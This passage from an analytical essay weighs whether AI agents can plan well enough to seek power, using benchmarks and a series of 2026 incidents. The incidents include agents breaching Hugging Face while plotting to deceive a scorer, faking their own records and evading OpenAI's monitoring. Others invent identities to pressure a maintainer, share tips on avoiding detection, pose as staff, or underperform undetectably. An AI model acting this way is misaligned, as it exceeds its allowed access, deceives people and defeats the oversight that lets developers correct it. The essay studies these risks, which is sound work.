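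Anthropic suspects that many of these problems come from training models to be helpful, which led Claudius to run the shop like a friend who wants to be nice. A model trained to bargain hard might resist better. The Arena results suggest that later models can be tough with their suppliers when told to win, although at least one of them, Opus 4.8, was still easy for fraudulent wholesalers to cheat.

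Andon Labs has also tested agents in real businesses. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) lists seven vending machines that agents ran in the offices of AI companies and related firms, and the company has since opened a café and a store. Petersson told Fortune (2026) that the agents do better with simpler operations. The café and the store are messier because they involve contractors, baristas and city regulators. A plan to take power would depend on many more people, most of whom would not work for the agent.

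### Diplomacy and Civilization

Strategy games add opponents who try to win. In Diplomacy, seven players control the great powers of Europe before the First World War, and they all move at the same time, without dice. No player can get far without allies, but only one can win outright, so alliances tend to end in betrayal. Players can negotiate between moves in "full-press" games but not in "no-press" games.

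In the best-known result against people, Meta reported in 2022 that its program Cicero scored more than twice the average of its human opponents over 40 online games of full-press Diplomacy. Meta had trained Cicero on many thousands of human games, and a separate planning component chose its moves while a language model wrote its messages. Because Cicero was built for this one game, its success is weak evidence that a general-purpose agent would plan equally well.

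*DipLLM* (2025) describes a later, more direct use of a language model, which was trained further on no-press Diplomacy, a version of the game without negotiation. The model played one power while copies of a rival program played the other six. The rivals included Cicero without the search for better moves that normally strengthens it. DipLLM won 22.3% of its games, survived without winning in 50.3% and lost all its territory in 27.4%. A player of equal strength would win at most one game in seven, or 14.3%. DipLLM was clearly better than these opponents at choosing moves, but the games did not test whether it could persuade other players to form alliances.

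General-purpose models can also play the full game. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, built software that lets any language model play full-press Diplomacy without special training. Larger models played best, though smaller ones managed adequately. Results vary greatly between matches, so ranking the models takes many games. The experiments compare models with one another, and outperforming other models is much easier than beating experienced humans.

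Civilization-type games more closely resemble the problem of gaining power slowly. Each player builds up a country over many turns, dividing the same resources among research, cities, expansion, diplomacy and war. *SAGA* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives several reasons why language-model agents play badly. The agents misjudge where things are on the map. They also receive the whole state of a growing empire in one prompt and plan everything at once, so they favor whatever is urgent and sacrifice investments, starting with city development. Their only feedback is a score at the end, so they don't learn from one game to the next.

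SAGA plans separately for each area and lets the agent carry lessons from one game to the next. It scored higher on average than five other language-model agents, and its fifth game was better than its first on all four maps. These improvements came from how the software organized the model's work, so some of the short-sightedness seen in such agents may be easy to reduce. However, beating five other language-model agents doesn't prove that SAGA plays well.

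Training the model itself to look further ahead is harder because the score during the game is an unreliable guide. A player who spends heavily on cities may have a low score for many turns before benefiting from them. *Rome Wasn't Built in One Turn* (2026) compares pairs of positions in eight strategy games and finds that the current score can mislead about long-term prospects in 8% to 68% of pairs, depending on the game. The difficulty with delayed rewards that Barak and Edelman described therefore appears even in games that researchers can replay as often as they like.

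An agent can also plan well without acting on its plan. *CivBench* (2026) tests agents in Civilization VI partly to examine the gap between what an agent knows about the game and what it does. In an early example from Vending-Bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote careful daily summaries of its business but never reread them.

### A practice attack on a company network

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones" to measure whether a model can complete an attack, from first exploring the network to controlling all of it. The attack has 32 steps, none of which requires persuading anyone, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert 20 hours.

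Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, completing all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. The seven failed attempts therefore averaged about 18 steps, a little over half.

AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos, which finished in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos also completed a second simulated attack, "Cooling Tower," in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had completed before. With only ten attempts, three successes are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, and six with about 26% to 88%. The first success on Cooling Tower is better evidence of improvement than the rise from three to six.

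Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Opus 5 places it between the company's Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 in overall cyber ability. Opus 5 was substantially worse than Mythos 5 at exploiting the weaknesses it found. Anthropic did not specifically train Opus 5 for cyber work and attributes any such skill to general improvement. If so, developers can make models better at cyberattacks without intending to.

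The practice network had no active defenders or defensive software. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* notes that an agent also faced no consequences for setting off an alert. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company networks once it had access to them.

The earlier formula for covert plans gives a rough idea of how much this matters. If the newer version's true success rate is 60%, and defenders have an independent 5% chance of noticing and stopping the attack at each of the 32 steps, the success rate falls to about 12%. With a 10% chance at each step, it falls to about 2%. Both detection chances are invented, and real ones could be much lower, since many companies have poor security and an agent that expected defenders might act more quietly.

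These results still challenge the planning objection most. An agent completed a long chain of dependent steps and gained control of a system, and it succeeded often enough to matter. But each step gives quick feedback, as METR's tasks do, and 20 hours is short for a plan. Taking over a network could be an early stage of seizing power, but the later stages would depend on what people did after they noticed.

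### Keeping to an assigned goal

A long plan also fails if the agent stops pursuing its goal. Goal drift is an agent's tendency to depart over time from the goal its instructions gave it. In a 2025 technical report, Arike and colleagues tested agents over histories of more than 100,000 tokens. Some agents met competing goals along the way. Others first had to pursue a different goal as a means to the main one, and the researchers measured whether they returned to the main goal afterward.

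Every agent drifted more when the task required it to adapt over a long period and the researchers pressured it to change course. This seems to be partly because agents became more likely to repeat patterns from their own history as it grew. An agent that has spent a hundred steps acquiring something as a means to a goal may keep acquiring it out of something like habit. That habit could produce power-seeking without any plan if the agent was acquiring money or access, but it would also spoil a plan that required a change of tactics.

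Recent models resist the pressure better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) describes agents told to maximize profit for a fictional hedge fund in a stock-trading simulation. They mostly kept to that goal even under pressure to abandon it. But when the researchers gave them the history of a weaker agent that had already drifted from the goal, they often continued the drift.

Long projects usually involve handovers, as when software condenses an agent's history, one agent continues another's work, or a company replaces an old model with a new one. A plan that lasts for years would involve many handovers, and each could pass on a mistake about the goal. An agent can reduce this risk by keeping a clear record of its aim, but if it were plotting in secret, that record would be evidence for investigators.

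Better goal-keeping makes agents more trustworthy on long assignments, but it also removes a current limit on deception, because an agent that can't keep to an aim over a long history can't keep to a hidden one either. The planning objection is getting weaker on this point because customers will pay for agents that stay on task.

### Opposition, stakes and motives

The tests resemble a seizure of power in different ways, and none has all of the features together.

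| Test | Length | Opposition | Cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench 2 and the Arena | A simulated year | Cheating suppliers; in the Arena, rival AI agents | Simulated money |
| Project Vend | Months of real time | Employees and journalists trying to fool the agent | Small real losses, which the owners could absorb |
| Diplomacy and Civilization | Many turns of one game | Other players, usually programs | The game, after which a new one starts |
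| "The Last Ones" | About 20 hours for a human expert | None | None, even for setting off alerts |
| Goal-drift experiments | Histories of over 100,000 tokens | Pressure to adopt another goal | Performance in a simulation |

Only Project Vend put an agent against alert humans for months, and the humans fooled it repeatedly. They were doing it for fun, with no careers or freedom at stake, and Anthropic noticed that many eventually got bored and stopped. People defending a government would try harder and would not stop out of boredom. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025, and the time horizons METR measures have grown a great deal since. Repeating Project Vend with the strongest models of late 2026 would be more informative than another simulated year.

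Every test also allows another attempt. When a run of the practice attack fails, AISI loses some computing time. A six-in-ten success rate looks impressive under those conditions, but it would be poor odds for an agent that expected operators to shut down every copy of it after one failure. Developers can also train models on repeatable tests, so scores on simulated businesses may rise faster than the ability to manage a real situation that happens once.

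The designers chose the goal in every test, so the results are evidence about the agents' ability and don't show whether any of them would adopt a long-term aim of its own. Opus 5 cheated its customers to raise its balance at the end of a simulated year, when the simulation ended. An agent's lack of a long-term aim would protect people less if someone else supplied one. If a person told an agent to gain control of a company, the outcome would then depend only on the agent's ability, its willingness to obey and the company's defenses.

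## Unauthorized actions by AI agents in 2026

In 2026, AI agents in tests and training runs repeatedly acted against real organizations that had not agreed to take part. Nobody had assigned these actions, and some of the targets fought back, so the incidents test the planning objection in ways that simulations can't. But much of the evidence comes from the companies involved or from outsiders with partial records.

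### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which stores and shares AI models and datasets for developers. OpenAI gave three outside investigators, two from METR and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research, access to the agents' records for six days. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

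The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym. Each had to break into a target program through one specified weakness and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the targets can't be broken into that way. Starting on July 7, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep separate from one another. But they shared an internal store of software packages, and on the evening of July 8, an agent with an impossible task used it to leave a request for help. Within hours, more than 50 agents were using the store as a message board.

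The agents soon worked out how to produce the flag for any task. They held off submitting the flags because, after reading the paper that describes ExploitGym, they believed the scorer would check their records and disqualify them. They began working together on a way to deceive the scorer. One agent with a large budget sent out hundreds of assignments, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had worked on something that came from it, directly or through other agents.

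The attack grew out of this project because agents hoped that Hugging Face held records of other test runs that would reveal how the scorer worked. On July 10, one of them found working login credentials exposed on the internet. The next day, agents got into the company's servers, and hundreds dropped other work to join. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours, over 90% took part, although they recognized that the attack was unethical and outside their task.

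Fortune (2026) gives a slightly different motive, that the agents were looking for answers that would let them pass the test. It also quotes a Hugging Face employee who concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things." Wijk and colleagues think the scorer mattered more, because many agents were already sure that their tasks had no legitimate solution. Under either motive, the agents would have had no use for access to Hugging Face after the test.

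Early on July 12, a large share of the agents, including all eleven main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. The investigators think an outside process ended their runs. Hugging Face shut out the rest on July 13. By then, the agents had not found a general way to deceive the scorer. The check they were trying to defeat didn't exist, because OpenAI had never set up the test to examine how an agent got its flag, and submitting the flag would have earned full marks.

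The agents therefore had the same strengths and weaknesses as on METR's tasks, which fits the objection. They did well at steps that gave quick feedback, such as getting from one server to the next. They did badly at a judgment they couldn't check until after they had submitted, and they spent days on a wrong guess about their own situation.

The opposition the agents faced is harder to reconcile with the objection. Hugging Face was a working company with security staff, whereas AISI's 32-step practice network had no defenders. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. The agents kept extending their access for about two days before Hugging Face stopped them.

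### Agents that gave up their own scores

The investigators also found evidence about how far ahead the agents cared about outcomes. Some agents persuaded others with little budget left to run experiments that would probably ruin the recruits' own tasks if the experiments failed. Others set up scripts to send information about the scorer to the board after they had submitted and were no longer running. One reasoned, in the investigators' paraphrase, that it wouldn't see the result but that helping would be altruistic.

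An agent that wanted only a high reward on its own episode would not do this. Carlsmith's suggestion that short episodes limit the risk assumes such an agent, so it is weaker if agents also work for the success of other copies. But the evidence is mixed. The agent that proposed the scripts removed its own just before submitting because it judged the risk to its task too high. One researcher noted that OpenAI had trained the agents to cooperate with other agents in certain cases, which may explain much of the helpfulness. The agents that benefited were also in runs that would last days rather than years.

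Even so, the project continued after individual agents stopped. The agent that started the board gave its notes to a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget, which took over the research. OpenAI had wiped an earlier message board on July 6, and agents built new ones within two days of starting again. After July 13, a later group found the July board and adopted some of its practices, such as signing messages to prove who had sent them. So a plan can last longer than any one agent's run, even if no agent plans beyond its own run.

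### What the agents hid, and who noticed

At least 20% of the agents whose records the investigators examined showed a clear interest in tampering with those records. About 7% succeeded in faking small parts of them, all in obvious trials. Whenever agents gave a reason, it was to fool the automated scorer, not people. The investigators found no agent that had erased its past actions.

They may have missed some. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, and they found that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, which could make the agents look less deceptive than they were. About 5% of the attackers were themselves copies of Sol, and the rest were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

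Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. Five days later, OpenAI said its models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The trouble had started earlier, with unexpected communication between agents that OpenAI traces back to May in its technical report. The Center for AI Safety says the communication seems to have begun when researchers failed to give a model a file it needed and the model tried to ask others for it.

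On June 26, an agent gained administrator rights over the shared package store. OpenAI's security staff began to investigate only after an outage on July 4. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed or failed to act on several such signs. After losing access to Hugging Face, agents compromised more of OpenAI's own systems, and by July 19 they again had administrator rights there. The agents therefore kept access longest inside OpenAI, which was supposed to be monitoring them.

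### Breaches during other security tests

On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into three real organizations during security tests. The earliest test was in April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic first described the breaches as closer to operational failure than to misalignment. MINT's *Agents and AI Security* (2026) reports that the company now blames its own security failure and two alignment problems in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm while pursuing a narrow task.

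Anthropic's test involved a real security failure. Claude was told that it had no internet access but was connected to the live internet, and the fictional target had the same name as a real website. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes a similar accident, in which the security firm invented a company name for a test and later discovered that it matched a real domain. An agent in this position may think it is attacking a practice target, so its conduct is weak evidence of power-seeking, but these cases show how easily a tester's small mistake can turn an exercise into a real intrusion.

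Google's AI models also hacked three companies during security tests. *Google AI models broke out of sandbox, hacked three companies* (Geller, 2026) attributes the breaches to the same kind of defect in the test environment that had affected OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The breaches happened in May but became public only in September, according to TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026). OpenAI also disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol had broken into a real website during one of Irregular's tests. The company says the model mistook the site for part of the simulation, according to the Indian newspaper Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests*.

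AISI's case is harder to explain as a mix-up. Between July 25 and 28, the institute ran one security challenge 122 times with seven models. It deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block cyber misuse. Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test* reports that agents in 10 runs took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

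In the most serious run, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project. It invented several online identities to pressure the project's volunteer maintainer, who refused the code. When someone publicly pointed out what it was doing, the agent edited its earlier messages and considered starting again under a new name. Agents in other runs found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left for them.

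On July 28, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems and contained the incident within about an hour. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, AISI identified these causes: the challenge was nearly impossible, nobody had told the agents not to deceive people, and no one was monitoring the runs live. AISI could not tell how far the agent believed it was in a fictional scenario. AISI thinks no real-world harm resulted.

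### Agents looking up statistics

The cases so far all began with a hacking exercise, in which an agent had a reason to look for weaknesses, but two others did not. In one of them, thousands of agents used an abandoned German wiki as a message board from May 24 to June 22. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that the agents were trading answers on a timed test, and that volunteers have since found more such sites. According to SiliconANGLE, some messages gave tips on avoiding detection, and others explained how to preserve information after an agent shuts down. When a moderator began deleting the messages in June, the agents created backup pages.

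The activity stopped soon afterward, and OpenAI employees then visited the wiki. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that the company said nothing publicly for weeks. The story came out in early September, and OpenAI has since confirmed that the agents were its own.

*Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) describes traces of agents that sent requests through a public web-security service to get around limits on their internet access. The clearer traces date from March 6 to September 16. Most of these agents seem to have been looking up facts to answer questions. On three occasions, after ordinary requests had failed, agents tried to break into the site that held the data. The targets were a digital library at the University of New Mexico, the public database Data USA, and, on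 June 20 and 21, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare.

Cable and colleagues saw only a few attempts in each case and no sign that any succeeded, though they warn that the public traces are incomplete. On September 23, the day they published, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that OpenAI agents had infiltrated several government websites. The Australian press called it a breach of Medicare, the country's public health insurance system, and OpenAI acknowledged its involvement. Cable and colleagues think the announcement probably covers the incident they found, in which case some attempts went further than the traces show.

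These attempts are small, but they matter to the objection. The agents were doing the kind of short, checkable, ordinary commercial work that the first premise describes, and they attempted a break-in because it looked like the quickest way to finish.

### The October tests on Epoch AI's website

The latest case came in October 2026, after months of publicity about earlier ones. The research company Trajectory Labs was testing whether agents would misbehave when given an impossible task. It asked them for the official answers to mathematics problems that don't exist and repeatedly told them never to give up. TecnoAndroid's *Gemini*, an Italian news report, says that on October 20 about 40 agents began probing the real website of Epoch AI, which developed FrontierMath, the problem set named in the task. Trajectory Labs identified the agents as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI has not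 verified this.

Epoch AI noticed and opened a channel for the agents to write to its staff. In three hours, it received 487 messages, some signed with the names of real employees, and more than 36,000 requests to a decoy it had set up. Trajectory Labs found out by reading the agents' records and warned Epoch AI the next morning.

The two organizations then moved the test to a copy of the site. On October 23, some agents worked out that it was a copy and reached the real one. When the testers blocked the addresses the agents had used, one agent found another address. Agents also built another message board in a shared store of software, as OpenAI's agents had done in July. From October 26, Epoch AI agreed to further tests in which agents had internet access, and the agents attacked its site again. Epoch AI says in *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* that no private data was accessed.

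The test shows that the behavior was not limited to one company's models and that it persisted after three months of warnings. Because Trajectory Labs designed the test to provoke misconduct, it can't show how often agents misbehave in normal use.

### The cases side by side

| Case | How long it lasted | Agents | Aim | Concealment | When it came to light | Control kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
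| Hugging Face | Message board July 8–13; attack July 11–13 | About 1,200, of which 700 attacked | Learning how a test was scored | Trials of faking their own records | July 16 | None at Hugging Face; some inside OpenAI until about July 19 |
| Anthropic's tests | Separate tests, from April | Not known | Completing the exercise | Not known | July 30 | None known |
| Google's tests | In May | Not known | Completing the exercise | Not known | September, four months later | None known |
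| AISI | July 25–28 | Those in 10 of 122 runs | Solving a challenge | False identities, edited messages | Noticed July 28; public by August 6 | None known |
| German wiki | Four weeks | Thousands | Answers to a timed test | Tips on avoiding detection | Noticed in June; public in September | None known |
| Australian health site | Two days | Not known | Looking up data | Requests sent through another service | September 23, three months later | None known |
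| Epoch AI | Three hours on October 20, then repeats | About 40 at first | Answers that didn't exist | Posing as staff | Same day | None |

### What supports the objection

None of these agents is known to have had a goal beyond its test or its question. The incidents resemble the earlier password example, in which a little unauthorized access is useful within hours. No agent gained control that people couldn't reverse. The attack on Hugging Face largely subsided when the coordinators' runs ended on July 12. At least one leading agent had already lost interest after finding no sign that the company's servers were related to its test.

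The activity was also discovered quickly wherever someone was looking. Hugging Face, AISI and Epoch AI each noticed it within hours or days. The agents were easy to spot because they acted on a large scale, as expected from the arithmetic of detection. The activity that went unnoticed longest consisted of modest requests or took place on a wiki that almost nobody used.

The longest delays in the table reflect how long companies took to disclose incidents more than how long agents went undetected. OpenAI's staff evidently knew about the wiki weeks before the public did. A developer can stop the agents without disclosing their misconduct, so a ten-week gap before publication does not mean the agents acted undetected for ten weeks. However, other possible targets had no warning during that time.

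### What weakens it

These incidents are evidence against the objection's last step, which infers that power-seeking is unlikely because the agents have no plan for a takeover. Agents with no known long-range goal gained credentials, administrator rights and outside servers because these helped with their immediate tasks. This is instrumental convergence over days. OpenAI calls the actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks."

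Premise 2 is also weaker than it looked, because exposure did not always end the agents' efforts. They made backup pages when the moderator deleted their messages, and they switched addresses when the testers blocked them. An agent can open a new account in seconds, while a human plotter identified by the police can't easily take on a new identity. Exposure stops an agent only if the defenders can find every copy and shut it down. They could in all these cases, because the developer or tester controlled the machines the agents ran on.

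Coordination also did not need much time or a shared master plan. Hundreds of copies of nearly the same model organized themselves within three days, without the slow and risky recruiting that exposes human conspiracies. Wijk and colleagues caution that it is hard to tell how much the coordination helped, since the agents never reached their goal. They also did not examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, giving her personal view on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot" and said it might be the last.

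The table can include only cases that someone discovered, several of them by luck. Cable and colleagues found theirs by searching a public archive months later. The known cases are therefore reassuring only to the extent that developers would notice less obvious ones. According to thezvi, OpenAI's latest system card reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scores about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but is better at evading monitoring in some tests and more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. OpenAI counted about half as many serious flags for misaligned behavior for GPT-6 Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Transformer reports that OpenAI also wrote that if GPT-6 Astra secretly underperformed on purpose, "we would likely be unable to catch it."
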